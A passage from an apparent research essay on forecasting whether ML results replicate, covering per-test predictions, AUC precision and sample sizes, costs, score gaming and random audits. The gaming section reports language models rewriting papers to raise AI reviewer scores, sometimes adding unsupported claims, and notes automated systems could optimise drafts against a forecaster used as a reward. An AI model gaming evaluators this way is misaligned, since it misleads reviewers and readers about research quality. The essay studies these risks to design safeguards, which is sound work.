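- Does the gain hold across seeds?
- Does it hold against a tuned baseline?
- Does it hold at another scale?
- Does it hold on fresh data?

A predictor could give a separate probability for each question or a single overall score. For a paper like the one on T-DiffRec, separate probabilities could show that the result is likely to hold across seeds but unlikely to hold against a tuned baseline, whereas a single score of 0.5 would hide the difference.

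An overall score also needs a rule for combining the tests. If a claim has to pass all five, and claims pass each test independently 85% of the time, 44% of claims succeed. Adding a sixth test would lower this base rate even if the papers stayed the same.

Separate outputs also give a better test of transfer, because an overall score could hide a real advantage on one test if the other four showed none. If luck and selection are the main causes of failure that psychology and ML share, the social-science data should help most with predicting whether a gain holds across seeds and little with predicting whether code runs. Researchers could register this expectation in advance.

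The main objection to separate outputs is that they divide scarce labels. 300 test results provide 300 labels for one question, or 60 for each of five. Many labels will also be missing, since nobody can rerun an experiment with new seeds if the code doesn't work. A model that shares most of its parameters across the five outputs would reduce the problem, but only if the causes of failure are related.

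I think researchers with a small budget should start with random seeds and tuned baselines. I expect social-science data to be much more useful for one than for the other, and one set of experiments can test both.

### How many claims

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of successes and n₀ for the number of failures,

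standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random successes both score above a random failure, and Q₂ is the probability that one random success scores above two random failures. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

| Successes | Failures | Standard error for an AUC of 0.70 | 95% interval |
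|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 0.083 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.068 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 257 | 43 | 0.038 | 0.62 to 0.78 |

The first row has as many claims as the third round of the Center for Open Science's challenge, which is too few to tell a nearly useless predictor from a very good one. The second row has the 60 labels each question gets when 300 are divided among five questions. In the last row, one claim in seven fails, so 300 claims give a less precise estimate than they would if half failed.

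Comparing two predictors takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, if the two predictors score different sets of claims, each needs 652 successes and 652 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.70. Detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.70 takes 158 of each.

Here all five predictors score the same claims, which helps because a lucky sample tends to favour them all. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to take this into account. The gap between two AUCs has a standard error of

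√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. With 150 successes and 150 failures, the chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.75 over 0.70 is roughly as follows.

| Correlation r | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 86% |

The combined and ML-only models share inputs and labels, so their AUCs may be highly correlated, but estimating that correlation requires a pilot study. If it is 0.5, the test would need about 320 successful and 320 failed replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in AUC.

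These figures assume accurate labels and one claim per paper. With the error rates from the earlier example of agent-run reproductions, an advantage of 0.05 would shrink to about 0.03, and detecting it would take about three times as many claims. Testing several claims per paper would also raise the number of claims needed.

The cost depends on the tests. Salunkhe and colleagues set a compute limit that works out at $192 per attempt, so running two methods with five seeds each would cost at most $1,920 per paper, or $576,000 for 300 papers. Baseline tuning and expert time would add to this. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 expert hours on 405 forecasting questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question, without running any experiments.

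### When people are rewarded for the score

The experiment so far measures accuracy on papers whose authors weren't trying to score well. If conferences or funders start using the scores, authors will have a reason to raise them without improving their results. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that once checks are part of the review process, they are "policy levers" and no longer neutral diagnostics.

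Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how easily authors could exploit AI reviewers. They had AI reviewers score 60 random papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model then used each paper's AI review to rewrite the paper in a single pass, without any new experiments. The researchers tried 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

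Most of the edits were stylistic. The rewritten papers had more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Some edits changed the content, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

Rewording a paper can't change whether its gain holds across seeds or against a tuned baseline, so it shouldn't change a prediction of either. Clearer writing can partly justify a higher score in a review, and even in a prediction of whether someone can rebuild the method from its description.

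Baumann and colleagues studied review scores, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with replicability predictors. Adding it to the five-way comparison would take little extra work. Researchers could have a language model rewrite every test paper without changing its methods or numbers, then score both versions. For the tests that don't depend on wording, any change in the score is an error.

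Wen and colleagues ran related checks on their model for forecasting which method wins. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did little harm to its accuracy. They also tested 289 superficial features suggested by a language model. For 34 of them, accuracy was below 62% on pairs where the feature pointed to the wrong method, compared with 77% overall.

Authors can't change statistical inputs just by rewriting, but they can still manipulate them. Suppose 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones report five seeds. If half of all papers are sound, a paper with five seeds has a 75% chance of being sound. Then suppose the score rewards five seeds, and some unsound papers report the best five of 20 runs. Once 60% of unsound papers report five seeds, the chance drops to 50%, and the seed count no longer helps predict soundness. Rewarding seeds isn't necessarily a mistake,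 because authors who honestly run more seeds do improve their evidence, but the predictor can't distinguish honest from selective reporting using the reported number alone.

Automated research systems could exploit a score more thoroughly because they can try many versions of a paper. If rewording a paper changes its score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will be about 0.13 above the average. Such optimization is plausible, since Wen and colleagues already suggest using their forecaster as a reward for training models that generate research ideas.

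### Random audits and their cost

One response is to retest a small random share of papers, regardless of their scores. Authors can't know which papers will be picked, and polished wording won't help a paper pass a retest.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish. Labs with more papers produced more "child" labs that copied their habits, which favoured fast and careless work. Without audits, false positives rose to the maximum in 99.8% of the simulations. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented this in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

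Those results depend on generous assumptions. The simulated auditors know each lab's true false-positive rate, although random errors of about 20% do not make the audits less effective. Labs in the worst third close if auditors pick them. Audited labs and their parent and child labs also become more careful, and most of the benefit comes from this assumed response. Barnett and colleagues say that only a real trial could show whether audits work.

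They estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. That may be ten times too high. It implies about $8,700 per audited paper, which is a month of an auditor's salary, but they assume that an auditor checks ten papers a month. At that pace, the cost would be about $17 per published paper.

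Those auditors would examine records without rerunning experiments. If an ML conference with 5,000 accepted papers retested 2% of them, small comparisons at $1,920 each would cost $192,000 in computing, or about $38 per accepted paper. Full reruns at SAI's average of at least $39,000 each would cost at least $3.9 million, or $780 per accepted paper.

Inspecting experiment logs would be an easier first step. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that common ML tools already produce such logs and that CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, accepted them as optional submissions, mainly to track computing use. A log recorded during the experiments could show that authors ran 20 random seeds and reported only five.

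Rare audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large. An author who gains g from a misleading paper has no reason to write it if

g < q · d · L

where q is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit finds the problem, and L the loss if it does. If q is 2% and d is 50%, the loss has to be more than 100 times the gain. With penalties that severe, people need to confirm every finding. Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates of up to 35% for AI tools that look for errors in papers.

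Audits would also supply labels from a random sample, collected after authors had adapted to the score. A falling AUC on those papers would suggest that the predictor is losing its value. But 100 audits a year, split evenly between successes and failures, would measure an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05. If gaming reduced the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, one year of audits probably couldn't confirm the drop.
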